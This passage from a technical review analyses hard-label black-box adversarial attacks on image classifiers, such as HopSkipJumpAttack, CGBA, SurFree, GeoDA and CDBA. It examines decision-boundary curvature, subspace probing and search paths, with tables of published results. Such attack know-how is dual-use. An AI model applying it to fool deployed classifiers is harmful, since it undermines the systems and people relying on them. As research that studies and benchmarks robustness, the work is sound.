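| HopSkipJumpAttack | 11.65 | 10.64 | 19.52 | 12.75 |
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 | 9.90 | 16.28 | 19.95 |
| ARS-OPT | 9.30 | 7.21 | 12.69 | 6.96 |
| Prior-OPT | 3.12 | 4.90 | 17.98 | 18.33 |
| PARS-OPT | 3.05 | 3.23 | 12.32 | 6.90 |
| ARS-OPT, probes in a subspace | 3.92 | 3.99 | 7.38 | 3.79 |

Momentum helped most in targeted attacks on Swin, where Sign-OPT had nearly stalled. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, ARS-OPT was slightly worse than Sign-OPT. ARS-OPT also replaces the line search with a fixed update step based on an estimate of L, so these comparisons do not show how much of the gain comes from the lookahead, let alone from curvature.

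Surrogates helped a lot in untargeted attacks but much less in targeted ones, and Prior-OPT did worse than plain Sign-OPT on Inception-v4. This may be because a targeted attack needs the boundary of a particular class. If the ray does not reach that class in the surrogate, Prior-OPT substitutes a different class, whose boundary may face a different direction.

The method in the last row uses no surrogate and restricts the random probes to a subspace of 9,408 dimensions, compared with 268,203 for the full Inception-v4 input. All four of its results are at least 40% lower than those of ordinary ARS-OPT, and the result for untargeted attacks on Inception-v4 is 58% lower. A suitable subspace reduces the sampling noise, as in QEBA. It also makes longer probes safe, because the limit of 2 tan α/√d then depends on the dimension of the subspace and on the angle measured within it.

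## How curved are the decision boundaries of trained networks?

Most of the examples so far set the boundary curvature κ to 1 or 100 for illustration. Anyone who has a network's weights can measure κ, and an attacker who sees only labels can estimate it.

### Measuring curvature with the weights

The full Hessian H has 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image and 22.7 billion for an ImageNet image, which would take up about 90 gigabytes in single precision. Researchers therefore usually compute the product Hv for one direction v at a time instead of building H. This requires the gradient of ∇S·v, which needs only a few times as much computation as an ordinary gradient. To measure curvature, they find a boundary point, usually with a white-box attack, and choose a direction there. They remove its component along the normal and scale the rest to length 1. The curvature along the resulting tangent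 direction v is κ(v) = vᵀHv/‖∇S‖.

Repeating this with random directions gives the average curvature. To find the largest principal curvature, one can repeatedly multiply a vector by the projected Hessian until it lines up with the most curved direction. On CIFAR-10, 3,072 such products give the whole matrix, and its eigenvalues give every principal curvature.

ReLU activations output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The scores of networks that use them are linear within small regions, so the decision boundary consists of flat pieces. As *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* points out, its curvature is zero or undefined everywhere, and published values for such networks come from finite differences. This method compares the gradients at two nearby points, which in effect measures a smoothed version of the boundary. The result depends on the distance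 between the points, which should be close to the probe step to predict errors in an attack.

### Estimating curvature from labels

An attacker can roughly estimate the boundary's average curvature κ̄ by sending random probes from a point almost exactly on the boundary and counting the answers. The share that return +1 is about Φ(κ̄δ√d/2), where κ̄ is positive if the boundary curves around the original input. With δ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, an average curvature of 0.1 would raise the share from 50% to 61%, an increase of about two standard errors for 100 probes.

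Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, estimates boundary curvature during an attack, in the single plane that contains the original image, the current boundary point and the estimated normal. In each round, the attack finds a second boundary point by searching along a semicircle whose diameter joins the original image to the current boundary point. Many circles pass through both boundary points, and their nearest points to the original image form a curve. A binary search along this curve finds where the label changes, which determines one circle.

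Let γ be the angle between the rays to the two boundary points, and θ the angle at which the label changes. If the distance D from the original to the current point counts as one unit, the centre of the circle is at (a, b), where

a = tan γ / (2(tan γ − tan θ)) and b = a tan θ,

and the estimate is

κ̂ = 1 / √((a − 1)² + b²).

Because of the choice of unit, κ̂ is the curvature multiplied by D. One has to divide it by D to get κ.

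The estimate considers only circles that bulge towards the original, so it treats a boundary that curves around the original as flat. It also cannot exceed 2/sin γ, because no circle through two points can have a radius smaller than half the distance between them. An estimate of 30 is therefore possible only if the attack has turned the ray by less than 4 degrees. Sun discards values above 1,000 as unreliable, since they occur when the attack has almost stopped moving.

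The third limitation is that the plane rarely contains the true normal. Let p be the length of the projection of n onto the plane. Restricting S to the plane shortens its gradient to p‖∇S‖ but leaves the second derivative along the slice unchanged, so the curve in the plane has curvature κ(v)/p. A poor estimate of the normal makes p smaller, so the boundary looks more curved than it is. Sun found that the typical κ̂ fell from 6.0 to 4.4 when the attack started with 40 queries per normal estimate instead of 10. Sun suggests that a better estimate leads the attack into flatter regions, but a larger p may also explain the drop.

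### The estimated values

Sun reports average logarithms for different distances from the original. These must be natural logarithms, because some averages are above 3 and the base-10 logarithm of a value below 1,000 is always less than 3. The table converts some of the averages into κ, using the middle of each distance range. The networks are a WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, both with standard training.

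| Attack | Distance | Typical κ̂ | Typical κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 4 to 5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 1 to 2 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 0 to 10 | 9.3 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 30 to 40 | 26 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0 to 10 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 30 to 40 | 0.41 | 0.012 |

In Sun's units, ImageNet boundaries look far more curved than CIFAR-10 boundaries in targeted attacks. Most of this difference disappears after the conversion because ImageNet distances are about ten times longer. The difference between targeted and untargeted attacks remains. An untargeted attack can use whichever wrong class is closest, while a targeted attack has to follow the boundary of one particular class.

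The absolute values of κ̂ are uncertain by about a factor of ten. In the main results, the typical κ̂ for a standard CIFAR-10 classifier at distances between 1 and 2 was 0.53. The test with 10 to 40 starting queries also used a standard CIFAR-10 classifier and the same range of distances, but its typical κ̂ was between 4.4 and 6.0. Sun does not explain the gap. Individual estimates also vary widely, with a standard deviation of about a factor of three in either direction (1.1 in the natural logarithm).

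### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

A single planar slice of the boundary cannot show how its curvature varies across thousands of directions. In 2017, Fawzi and colleagues studied two CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and NiN, by computing the principal curvatures at the boundary point nearest each of 1,000 test images. Most were close to zero, but a few were clearly positive or negative.

They also found that different images share the curved directions. They merged the most curved directions from 100 training images and measured the curvature along the merged directions at boundary points near other images. On LeNet, the curvature was much higher along these directions than along random ones.

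Adversarial perturbations lie to a large extent in the span of the first 200 of these shared directions. Their projections onto this span had 0.64 of their full length on LeNet and 0.60 on NiN. For a random vector the fraction is 0.25, which matches the expected √(200/3,072). Noise confined to the 200 directions also caused more errors than equally strong noise outside them.

Fawzi and colleagues' printed projection formula uses the raw gradient, but this does not undermine their main finding. If their code used it too, the matrix would keep some of the Hessian's entries for the normal direction. That would change the matrix by at most rank two, which cannot make thousands of eigenvalues look close to zero. The average curvature could still be wrong, because one large false eigenvalue can change it.

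Paiton and colleagues measured curvature on newer networks and at more kinds of boundary point. Their main comparison is between two ResNet-50 networks for CIFAR-10, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. They replaced ReLU with ELU, a smooth alternative, so that the networks would have proper second derivatives, and trained them from scratch. The networks classify 95% and 91% of unmodified test images correctly, respectively. The main text describes 50 boundary points, while the appendix describes 50 test images with ten adversarial directions each.

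They find these directions one at a time. The first leads to the nearest boundary point that the optimiser can find, and each later one leads to the nearest point at right angles to all the earlier directions. They then compute the principal curvatures in the whole input space, in the subspace spanned by the adversarial directions, and in random subspaces.

The larger curvatures in the adversarial subspaces support the idea that a boundary curves mostly along a few directions and that attacks tend to use them. If it curved equally in every direction, the choice of subspace would make no difference. Paiton and colleagues plot their curvatures instead of listing them, so their results are more useful for such comparisons than for exact values.

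The average curvature was also higher between a test image and an adversarial image than between two test images. A targeted attack often starts on the line between two ordinary images and ends close to one of them, so it may meet a more curved boundary as it progresses. Sun's estimates for ImageNet are consistent with this, with κ rising from 0.42 at distances of 70 to 80 to 1.9 at distances below 10. On CIFAR-10, κ instead falls from 1.1 at distances of 4 to 5 to 0.38 at distances below 1. However, the two methods measure different things. Paiton and colleagues average curvature over all directions, so positive and negative values partly cancel, while Sun follows a single curve.

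The 2017 description therefore still holds, but "a few" directions needs qualifying. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, Paiton and colleagues found 50 perpendicular directions with a nearby boundary, and they stopped at 50 only to limit the computation. Within the subspaces spanned by these directions, the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly. They take this as evidence against an older explanation that adversarial examples are isolated points or sharp spikes in the boundary.

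### Which way does the boundary bend?

Fawzi and colleagues report that the decision boundary near natural images has negative curvature on average. In their sign convention, a boundary with negative curvature curves around the original image, which adds to the offset left by binary search.

But their table gives the opposite sign, with positive average curvature for 97% of original images on LeNet and 94% on NiN. They may have reversed the order of the scores, as they do in their detection algorithm. They use the sign to tell original images from adversarial ones, which works because a boundary that curves around one class bulges towards the other. The method therefore works with either sign, as long as the asymmetry is consistent.

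Paiton and colleagues also report negative average curvature for networks with standard training, but their sign convention may be the opposite of the one Fawzi and colleagues use. They state the limit on curvature at the nearest boundary point for positive values, but that limit applies to a boundary that curves around the image, which Fawzi and colleagues would call negative. Sun's method cannot determine which way these boundaries curve, because it treats a boundary of that shape as flat. Counting the answers to long probes could determine this using only labels.

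### Does training flatten the boundary?

Several earlier studies concluded that adversarial training makes a network flatter and that flattening a network makes it more robust. They mostly measured the flatness of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) describes a method by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that penalises the Hessian of the loss during training. The resulting networks were about as robust as adversarially trained ones.

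A flatter loss does not necessarily mean a flatter boundary. With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^S), and its Hessian is

q H + q(1 − q) ∇S∇Sᵀ,

where q is the probability that the network gives to the wrong class. The second term has nothing to do with the boundary's shape. It becomes smaller if the gradient gets shorter, even if the boundary stays where it is. Both terms are also close to zero at a training image that the network classifies with great confidence.

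Srinivas and colleagues similarly object that robust networks have small gradients, which on their own lead to small Hessians. They therefore divide the size of the Hessian by the length of the gradient and call the result normalised curvature. They found that it was similar on training and test images, whereas the size of the Hessian was not. For the margin function S, multiplying the normalised curvature by δ/2 gives τ, the half-width of the uncertain band.

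They also use the ratio to train flatter networks without computing a Hessian. They prove that the curvature of the whole network is at most a sum of terms that depend on the curvature and slope of each layer. They replace ReLU with a smooth activation whose normalised curvature is at most β, and penalise large values of β during training. As β approaches zero, the activation approaches a straight line. In their measurements, the resulting networks had much lower curvature than standard ones and similar accuracy.

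Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary directly and confirmed that adversarial training flattens it. The flattening was stronger near adversarial images than between test images, and stronger in adversarial subspaces than in random ones. Training affected the curvature much more than architecture did. A larger network, WideResNet-70-16, gave similar results, though they tested it on only ten images. By contrast, *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* shows theoretically that some principal curvatures grow exponentially with depth in networks with random weights. Training evidently matters more than depth.

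Sun compared standard networks with ten adversarially trained ones from RobustBench, a public collection of networks ranked by robust accuracy (accuracy under attack). At distances of 1 to 2 on CIFAR-10, κ̂ was 0.53 for the standard network and between 0.036 and 0.19 for the robust ones. At distances of 30 to 40 on ImageNet, it was 26 for the standard network and between 1.2 and 2.2 for the robust ones. Training networks to resist ordinary image corruptions, such as blur, lowered the ImageNet value by only 31% to 41%.

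Sun concludes that networks with more curved boundaries are more vulnerable, but the robust networks follow this pattern only loosely. The three CIFAR-10 networks with defences against Euclidean attacks had robust accuracies of 66%, 79% and 84%, with κ̂ of 0.17, 0.036 and 0.044 respectively. At distances of 5 to 6, the least and most robust of the three had almost the same curvature.

Comparing networks at equal distances is also problematic, because the nearest boundary point is much closer in a standard network than in a robust one. On Paiton and colleagues' standard ResNet-50, a perturbation of length 0.25 causes errors on nearly all images. Their robust one still classifies 36% of images correctly after a perturbation of length 1. A distance of 1 to 2 is therefore far beyond the nearest boundary for the standard network but not for the robust one. Sun's standard CIFAR-10 network has a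 κ̂ of only 0.19 at distances below 1, which is no higher than that of the most curved robust network at 1 to 2. On ImageNet, the standard network still has a κ̂ of 9.3 at distances below 10, so a gap remains. Paiton and colleagues' comparison avoids the problem near adversarial images, because it measures each network at its own nearby boundary points.

### Curvatures of 39,000 to 69,000

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much larger figures in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, which compares eight ways of choosing an attack's starting point on ImageNet with ResNet-50. The average "curvature" ranges from 39,408 to 68,502. If the higher figure were a boundary curvature, the radius of curvature would be 0.000015, about 1/270 of the change from one 8-bit colour level to the next.

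According to an appendix, these are estimates of the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian. Liu and colleagues do not divide by the length of the gradient or project onto the tangent plane. At the boundary, q is one half, so the two-class formula gives a loss Hessian of ½H + ¼∇S∇Sᵀ. ResNet-50 uses ReLU, so H is zero almost everywhere and only the second term remains. The largest eigenvalue of that term is ¼‖∇S‖², and the corresponding eigenvector is normal to the boundary.

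If two classes dominate at the starting points, the published averages therefore correspond to gradient lengths of about 400 to 520 and measure how steeply the scores change across the boundary. Dividing 68,502 by the length of the loss gradient, about 262, also gives about 262. Even this normalised value is not a boundary curvature, because it lies entirely in the normal direction and becomes zero when projected onto the tangent plane.

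Liu and colleagues say that a high eigenvalue at the boundary leads to faster progress. But scaling up a network's scores raises this eigenvalue without changing any label, so steepness alone cannot affect a hard-label attack.

Some starting methods from their comparison are shown below. The Euclidean distance is the average distance from the original image to the starting point.

| Starting direction | Average loss curvature | Average Euclidean distance |
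|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' frequency-based noise | 68,502 | 28.9 |
| Liu and colleagues' coloured squares | 58,308 | 35.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 58,736 | 49.4 |
| RayS | 58,167 | 147.8 |
| ADBA | 39,408 | 114.9 |

The method with the highest loss curvature starts closest to the original image, but coloured squares, Gaussian noise and RayS, an earlier attack, have almost the same curvature at very different distances. RayS and ADBA, another earlier attack, should start in the same direction, since Liu and colleagues describe both as changing every pixel by the same amount. The difference between their figures is unexplained.

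In the same paper, the proposed attack moves through regions of higher loss curvature than ADBA does, yet reduces the distance faster. The two attacks start from different points and search differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of curvature. Sun finds the opposite pattern for the curvature of the boundary itself. Untargeted attacks usually progress faster than targeted ones, and they meet flatter boundaries. Sun warns against treating curvature as a measure of an attack's speed.

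The figures in Liu and colleagues' table are consistent with the finding that curvature gives probes the wrong sign. They mostly describe the slope across the boundary, whereas the finding concerns how the boundary bends along the tangent plane.

### Which limit binds?

If a boundary has the same curvature κ in every direction, the step-size limit of 1/(κ√d) is √d/(κD) times HopSkipJumpAttack's step of D/d. Sun's κ̂ estimates κD, so curvature is not a problem for the attack as long as κ̂ is well below √d, which is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet.

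The table shows this comparison for some of Sun's standard networks, assuming that every direction is as curved as the one Sun measured. This assumption is pessimistic if most directions are nearly flat.

| Attack and distance | Curvature limit on δ | HopSkipJumpAttack's δ | Limit ÷ δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, targeted, 1.5 | 0.051 | 0.00049 | 104 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted, 4.5 | 0.017 | 0.0015 | 11 |
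| ImageNet, targeted, 5 | 0.0014 | 0.000033 | 42 |
| ImageNet, targeted, 35 | 0.0035 | 0.00023 | 15 |
| ImageNet, untargeted, 5 | 0.025 | 0.000033 | 758 |

The attack's probes are at least 11 times shorter than the limit in every row. Because of the unexplained gap in the CIFAR-10 results, the true curvatures could be ten times higher. The probes in the second row would then be close to the limit, but only if the boundary curved that much in every direction.

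Sun's method misses boundaries that curve around the original, but at the nearest boundary point this kind of curvature cannot exceed 1/D. The corresponding κ̂ is at most 1, which is harmless on either dataset. These limits may not hold at boundary points further from the original.

With exact pixel values, the offset left by binary search matters more than curvature. The offset can reach 0.65 standard deviations of a probe's movement along the normal on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on ImageNet, while the curvatures in the table shift the threshold by at most 0.044. HopSkipJumpAttack could therefore use longer probes. For the targeted attacks at distances of 1.5 and 35, with h set to the full search tolerance, the formula √(2h/κ) gives a best step about 14 times longer on CIFAR-10 and 5 times longer on ImageNet. The longer steps would reduce the extra probes that the largest offset requires from 17%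 to about 1% on CIFAR-10 and from 32% to about 5% on ImageNet. These modest gains are calculated from the formulas, not measured in a test.

Curvature matters more if the attack draws its probes from a subspace of curved directions. Suppose that Fawzi and colleagues' 200 shared directions contain all the curvature and 64% of the normal's length. Probes confined to those directions encounter about 15 times the average curvature that ordinary probes do, and they detect only 64% of the gradient. With the smaller dimension taken into account, the limit on δ falls by a factor of about 6. However, for small batches, the cosine between the estimated and true directions rises by a factor of 2.5, an improvement that would otherwise require about six times as many probes. Confining the probes is therefore worthwhile at HopSkipJumpAttack's step, because the reduced limit is usually still far larger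 than the step.

Curvature could become the binding limit for an attacker who can submit only 8-bit images. The shortest possible probe is then 0.0039 long, which is slightly above the curvature limit of 0.0035 for the targeted ImageNet attack at a distance of 35 and nearly three times the limit at a distance of 5. For the untargeted attack at a distance of 5, the limit of 0.025 would still allow a probe that changes about 40 colour values by one level each.

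## How do attacks adapt to a curved boundary?

Curvature affects an attack at two very different scales, that of its probes and that of its moves between boundary points. It has little effect on HopSkipJumpAttack's probes as long as κD, the quantity that Sun's κ̂ estimates, is well below √d. But a move from one boundary point to the next can cover a large part of the distance D to the original image, so even slight curvature can disrupt it. For targeted attacks on ImageNet at distances of 30 to 40, κ̂ is typically 26, which is too small to disrupt the probes but large enough to seriously hinder the moves.

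### Probing in fewer dimensions

Most work on estimating the normal tries to reduce sampling noise. In QEBA, Li and colleagues draw random vectors in a k-dimensional space, where k is smaller than d, and multiply each one by a fixed basis to get an image-sized probe. They build the basis from coarse spatial patterns, low frequencies or what they call intrinsic components. NonLinear-BA replaces the fixed basis with a nonlinear function.

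With ρ again standing for the fraction of the normal's length that lies in the subspace, the flat-boundary cosine becomes approximately

ρ / √(1 + πk/(2B)).

With B = 100 probes, the cosine is 0.021 for the full 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet image and 0.14ρ for a subspace of 3,072 dimensions. The subspace is therefore better if it holds more than about 14% of the normal's length, which is the share a random subspace would hold, so the attacker only has to choose better than at random. At ρ = 0.5 the cosine is 0.071, and reaching that in the full space would take 12 times as many probes.

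The curvature limit on the probe step changes by the same factor, from 1/(κ√d) to ρ/(κ√k), where the second κ is the curvature within the subspace. With κ = 1 in both cases and ρ = 0.5, the limit rises from 0.0026 to 0.0090. It rises less, or falls, if the subspace contains the directions in which the boundary bends most.

The attacker loses whatever part of the normal lies outside the subspace, so the cosine can never exceed ρ, however many probes the attack sends. In this example, though, the full space gives a better estimate only with more than about 72,000 probes. A more practical drawback is that the attack can no longer reach the nearest boundary point. If the boundary is flat and every change to the image must lie in the subspace, the nearest reachable point is 1/ρ times as far away.

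Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023) test this trade-off directly in *CGBA*. Their attack averages probes much as HopSkipJumpAttack does, but draws them from the low frequencies of the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. They varied the number of frequencies on 100 ImageNet images. The table shows the distances for CGBA in untargeted attacks and for CGBA-H, their variant for targeted attacks.

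| Dimensions | CGBA, 1,000 queries | CGBA, 10,000 queries | CGBA-H, 1,000 queries | CGBA-H, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84,672 | 10.49 | 1.19 | 57.85 | 11.17 |
| 37,632 | 7.02 | 0.96 | 57.41 | 10.07 |
| 9,408 | 5.29 | 0.88 | 55.32 | 9.57 |
| 2,352 | 4.72 | 1.05 | 55.62 | 10.08 |
| About 1,000 | 4.81 | 1.41 | 55.54 | 15.94 |

CGBA worked best in a subspace of 2,352 dimensions at 1,000 queries and 9,408 dimensions at 10,000, probably because the attack had begun to approach the nearest point the smaller subspace allows. Larger batches can't explain the change, because CGBA still uses fewer than 240 probes per round after 10,000 queries.

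According to the formula, increasing k improves the estimate as long as each added dimension holds more of the squared normal than ρ²/(k + 2B/π). When k is much larger than B, doubling k helps only if ρ grows by more than about 41%. The attacker doesn't know ρ, so in practice they have to try several values of k. PSBA, the progressive-scale attack by Zhang and colleagues, automates this. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, describes PSBA as a progressive, self-adaptive search for the best scale, which can be a spatial resolution, a frequency range or a part of the spectrum.

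### Moving as if the boundary were flat

If the boundary is flat, the nearest adversarial point lies along the normal from the original image, whichever boundary point the attack has reached. *GeoDA* and the untargeted version of qFool both use this. They estimate the normal at the current boundary point, then run a binary search from the original image in that direction. When the boundary is curved, even an exact normal doesn't lead to the nearest point, so *GeoDA* repeats the process at each new boundary point. *GeoDA* proves that this repetition converges to the smallest Euclidean perturbation if the curvature is bounded, and derives how best to divide the queries among the rounds.

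This kind of move is very sensitive to errors in the estimate. Suppose a flat boundary is at a distance of 1 from the original image, and the attack has reached a boundary point at a distance of 2. If the estimated normal has a cosine of 0.2 with the true one, a search along it from the original image meets the boundary at a distance of 5. With the same estimate, HopSkipJumpAttack would reach a distance of about 1.94 in its fourth round, because it moves from the current point and so keeps the progress of earlier rounds, while GeoDA's result depends only on the latest batch.

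Curvature can also make a search along the normal miss the adversarial region completely. Suppose that the region is the inside of a circle in the plane that contains the current ray and the normal, and let θ be the angle between them. The search misses if κ̂ sin θ is greater than 1. When κ̂ is 0.5, Sun's typical value for untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the search never misses such a region. When κ̂ is 9.3 or 26, the values for targeted attacks, the search misses unless the ray is already within a few degrees of the normal. GeoDA attempts only untargeted attacks, which typically avoid this problem.

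Tangent Attack keeps HopSkipJumpAttack's overall scheme but changes the direction of the update step. Reza and colleagues describe it as constructing a hemisphere around the current boundary point and finding where a line from the original image is tangent to it. On a flat boundary, that point gives the shortest distance of any on the hemisphere. In the example above, with an exact normal and a hemisphere of radius 0.5, the new distance is 1.43, compared with 1.53 for a step of 0.5 along the normal. But the tangent point lies further to the side, so it needs a wider adversarial region. It is adversarial only if the region's radius of curvature is at least 0.35, while a step along the normal needs 0.25. In a narrower region, the attack has to shrink the hemisphere, which reduces the gain.

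SurFree picks a random direction and searches for a nearer boundary point in the plane of that direction and the current ray, without estimating a normal. On a flat boundary, early in an attack, one random direction adds about 1/k to the squared cosine between the ray and the normal, while a batch of B probes used to estimate the normal adds about 2B/(πk). SurFree gains more per query than normal estimation only if it can test a direction with fewer than π/2 queries, which is hard to do.

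Reza and colleagues' tests only partly agree with this estimate. They report that CGBA beat SurFree in every subspace, but in their own figures SurFree's distance was smaller with 84,672 dimensions and 1,000 queries (8.93, against 10.49 for CGBA). Reducing the dimension to about 1,000 didn't help SurFree, whose distance was then 10.42. Under the formula, it should have gained as much as CGBA.

### Searching along a semicircle

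SurFree and CGBA search for the next boundary point along the same semicircle as Sun's method, whose diameter runs from the current boundary point to the original image. They use this curve because any angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle. If the boundary is a straight line through the current point, it therefore meets the semicircle again at the boundary point nearest the original.

CGBA searches along a semicircle from the current adversarial point to the original image, in the plane that contains the current ray and the estimated normal. It first tests the point at 45° to the ray, then at 67.5° and so on, halving the remaining angle each time until the label returns to the original class. It then repeatedly bisects the angle between an adversarial point and a non-adversarial one. The search must meet the boundary because one end of the semicircle is adversarial and the other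 is not. Every point on the semicircle is at least as close to the original as the current point is, so the distance can't increase, but it may not decrease. If the estimated normal leans the wrong way, the semicircle can leave the adversarial region immediately, and the search returns its starting point.

The estimated normal only has to select a good plane. In the flat example with a cosine of 0.2, the semicircle reaches 1.91, the best point in its plane. Sun measured the estimate's error within the selected plane by sending 100 more probes confined to it. On a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, the typical error was 48 degrees when CGBA's first batch had 10 probes, and 38 degrees when it had 40. A straight search along such an inaccurate estimate would often give poor results.

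Reza and colleagues also compared the two search paths on their own. Starting from the same boundary points on 1,000 ImageNet images, with the same estimated normals, the semicircle consistently found nearer points than the straight search. They then worked out both paths for a parabolic boundary whose width they could vary. In one case the original image is at a distance of 1 from the parabola's tip, and the current ray touches the curve at 45° to its axis. A straight search along the exact normal ends 2.83 away, no closer than it began, while the semicircle ends at 1.12. (One equation in this calculation has a plus sign where it needs a minus, but the result is correct.)

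### Narrow adversarial regions

The semicircle's advantage shrinks as curvature increases. A point on it at an angle ψ to the ray is at a distance of D cos ψ from the original and D sin ψ from the current boundary point. Suppose again that the adversarial region is a disc in the search plane. The tangent-ball condition for a probe then applies to this point as well, and the label changes where

tan ψ = sin θ / (cos θ + κ̂/2).

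On a flat boundary, ψ equals θ, the best possible angle. When κ̂ is large, ψ is close to zero. The semicircle starts at a right angle to the ray, so it soon leaves a narrow region, and the new boundary point is hardly closer than the old one.

CGBA-H first looks for a point inside the region. It tries points on the semicircle at half the angle between the ray and the estimated normal, then a quarter, and so on until one is adversarial. It then runs a binary search along the straight line from that point to the original image and stops at the near side of the region.

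The next table shows how much a single move shortens the distance when θ is 60° and the normal is exact. The figures are calculated for discs with three of Sun's typical curvatures and for a flat boundary.

| κ̂ | Straight along the normal | CGBA | CGBA-H | Best point in the plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat) | 50% | 50% | 42% | 50% |
| 0.5 (ImageNet, untargeted) | 30% | 35% | 34% | 35% |
| 9.3 (ImageNet, targeted, near) | Misses | 1.4% | 4.1% | 5.0% |
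| 26 (ImageNet, targeted, far) | Misses | 0.2% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

This agrees with experiments, in which CGBA is usually slightly better in untargeted attacks and CGBA-H is much better in targeted ones. Reza and colleagues also plotted slices of the boundary for five untargeted and five targeted attacks, and found narrower, more curved adversarial regions in the targeted ones. They observe that the boundary looks flatter from the original image as the attack gets closer; that is, κD falls as D falls. In their targeted attacks on PreActResNet-18, a CIFAR-10 classifier, CGBA-H led after 1,000 queries with a median of 1.257 to CGBA's 2.012, but CGBA was slightly ahead by 7,500 queries.

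An attack could also measure the curvature and use it to choose its next point, as Sun's CDBA does with the circle-fitting search described earlier. To save queries, CDBA first checks whether the extra search is likely to help. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, with 100 pairs of ImageNet images and 1,000 queries, the mean distance was 62.78 for CDBA, 63.91 for CGBA-H and 89.05 for CGBA. CDBA's gain over CGBA-H is under 2%, possibly because CGBA-H already comes close to the best point in a narrow region without knowing the curvature (see the table).

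Sun found that going all the way to that best point sometimes led to a poor local minimum, a boundary point that is nearer than its neighbours but not the nearest overall. CDBA therefore goes only part of the way, with a setting of 0.75. The full setting of 1 made the most progress per round in a CIFAR-10 test, but in the ImageNet comparison it ended at 64.23, slightly worse than CGBA-H.

An attack that starts from a better point avoids some of the difficult boundary. Reza and colleagues tried 50 images of the target class instead of one and kept the direction with the nearest boundary. This reduced the starting distance from about 85 to less than 55 but took about 110 extra queries.

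### How much of the improvement comes from the path?

Reza and colleagues' main comparison uses ResNet-50 and 1,000 ImageNet images, or 1,000 pairs for targeted attacks. The table gives median Euclidean distances.

| Attack | Dimensions searched | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 1,000 | Targeted, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 150,528 | 13.42 | 2.49 | 64.27 | 17.68 |
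| Tangent Attack | 150,528 | 13.98 | 2.46 | 63.09 | 16.95 |
| GeoDA | About 5,600 | 8.41 | 2.71 | – | – |
| SurFree | 37,632 | 8.44 | 1.58 | – | – |
| CGBA | 9,408 | 6.03 | 0.86 | 78.99 | 17.26 |
| CGBA-H | 9,408 | 5.78 | 0.91 | 56.01 | 9.47 |

The attacks differ in both subspace and search path, so the table can't show which difference matters more. HopSkipJumpAttack and Tangent Attack both search the full space and perform almost identically, which suggests that choosing a better point on a hemisphere makes little difference when the normal is so uncertain.

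The same paper's CIFAR-10 tests are more informative about the path, because every attack in them searches the full space. In untargeted attacks with 1,000 queries, CGBA's median distance was 23% below HopSkipJumpAttack's on one network and 33% below on another. After 10,000 queries, the gaps were 6% and 11%. On ImageNet, where CGBA also used a subspace, the gaps were 55% and 65%. GeoDA's median distance on CIFAR-10 was 1.296 after 10,000 queries on PreActResNet-18, compared with 0.161 for HopSkipJumpAttack, so GeoDA probably relies heavily on its subspace.

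Even on CIFAR-10, CGBA differs from HopSkipJumpAttack in more than its path. It starts with 30 probes per round instead of 100, and its probes are much longer. It draws each coefficient with a standard deviation σ of 0.0002, whatever the distance from the original. In the full CIFAR-10 space, the typical probe length is therefore 0.011, about 34 times HopSkipJumpAttack's step at a distance of 1. In the 9,408-dimensional ImageNet subspace, it is about 0.019 if the cosine transform preserves lengths.

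CGBA's search tolerance is 0.0001, half of σ, so the boundary offset is at most 0.5/ρ standard deviations of a probe's movement along the normal. At ρ = 0.5 this bound is 1, the same limit that HopSkipJumpAttack uses to derive its rule. The two attacks therefore keep a similar ratio of probe step to tolerance, but HopSkipJumpAttack shrinks the step and the tolerance as it approaches the original image. For κ = 1 and an offset h of 0.0001, the earlier formula √(2h/κ) gives a best step of 0.014, close to CGBA's step on CIFAR-10.

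In targeted attacks on ImageNet at distances below 10, Sun's typical κ is 1.9. If the boundary curved that much in every direction of the subspace, and ρ were 0.5, the limit on δ would be 0.0027. CGBA-H's fixed step is seven times longer, so its probes would retain only about 0.2% of their signal. Yet the attack reduces the median distance from 9.47 to 4.03 between 10,000 and 20,000 queries. Most directions in the subspace must therefore be much flatter than the one Sun measured, as Fawzi and colleagues found for the full input space.

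Neither Reza and colleagues nor Sun varied σ, so their experiments don't show whether the longer probes help. Their evidence on movement is better, because both compared search paths directly, and Reza and colleagues varied the curvature in their parabola calculation. *Back in Black* (2021), a review of black-box attacks, reports that QEBA gave clearly smaller distortions than HopSkipJumpAttack at the same number of queries with all three types of subspace, but this evidence concerns the whole attack rather than its individual parts.

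### Moving the search into an autoencoder

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and reconstructs the image from that code. In Latent Geometric Chords (LGC), published in May 2026, Khine and colleagues run CGBA's semicircle search on latent codes. If G is the decoder, z₀ the code of the original image and z the code being tested, each query submits

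x₀ + G(z) − G(z₀).

Subtracting G(z₀) removes most of the reconstruction error, so the original image keeps its fine detail.

Khine and colleagues say that this difference raises the number of available dimensions from k to as many as 2k. Their theorem gives 2k as an upper limit for the set of all differences between two decoded images. But in an attack on one image, z₀ is fixed, so the possible queries are a shifted copy of the decoder's outputs and have at most k dimensions.

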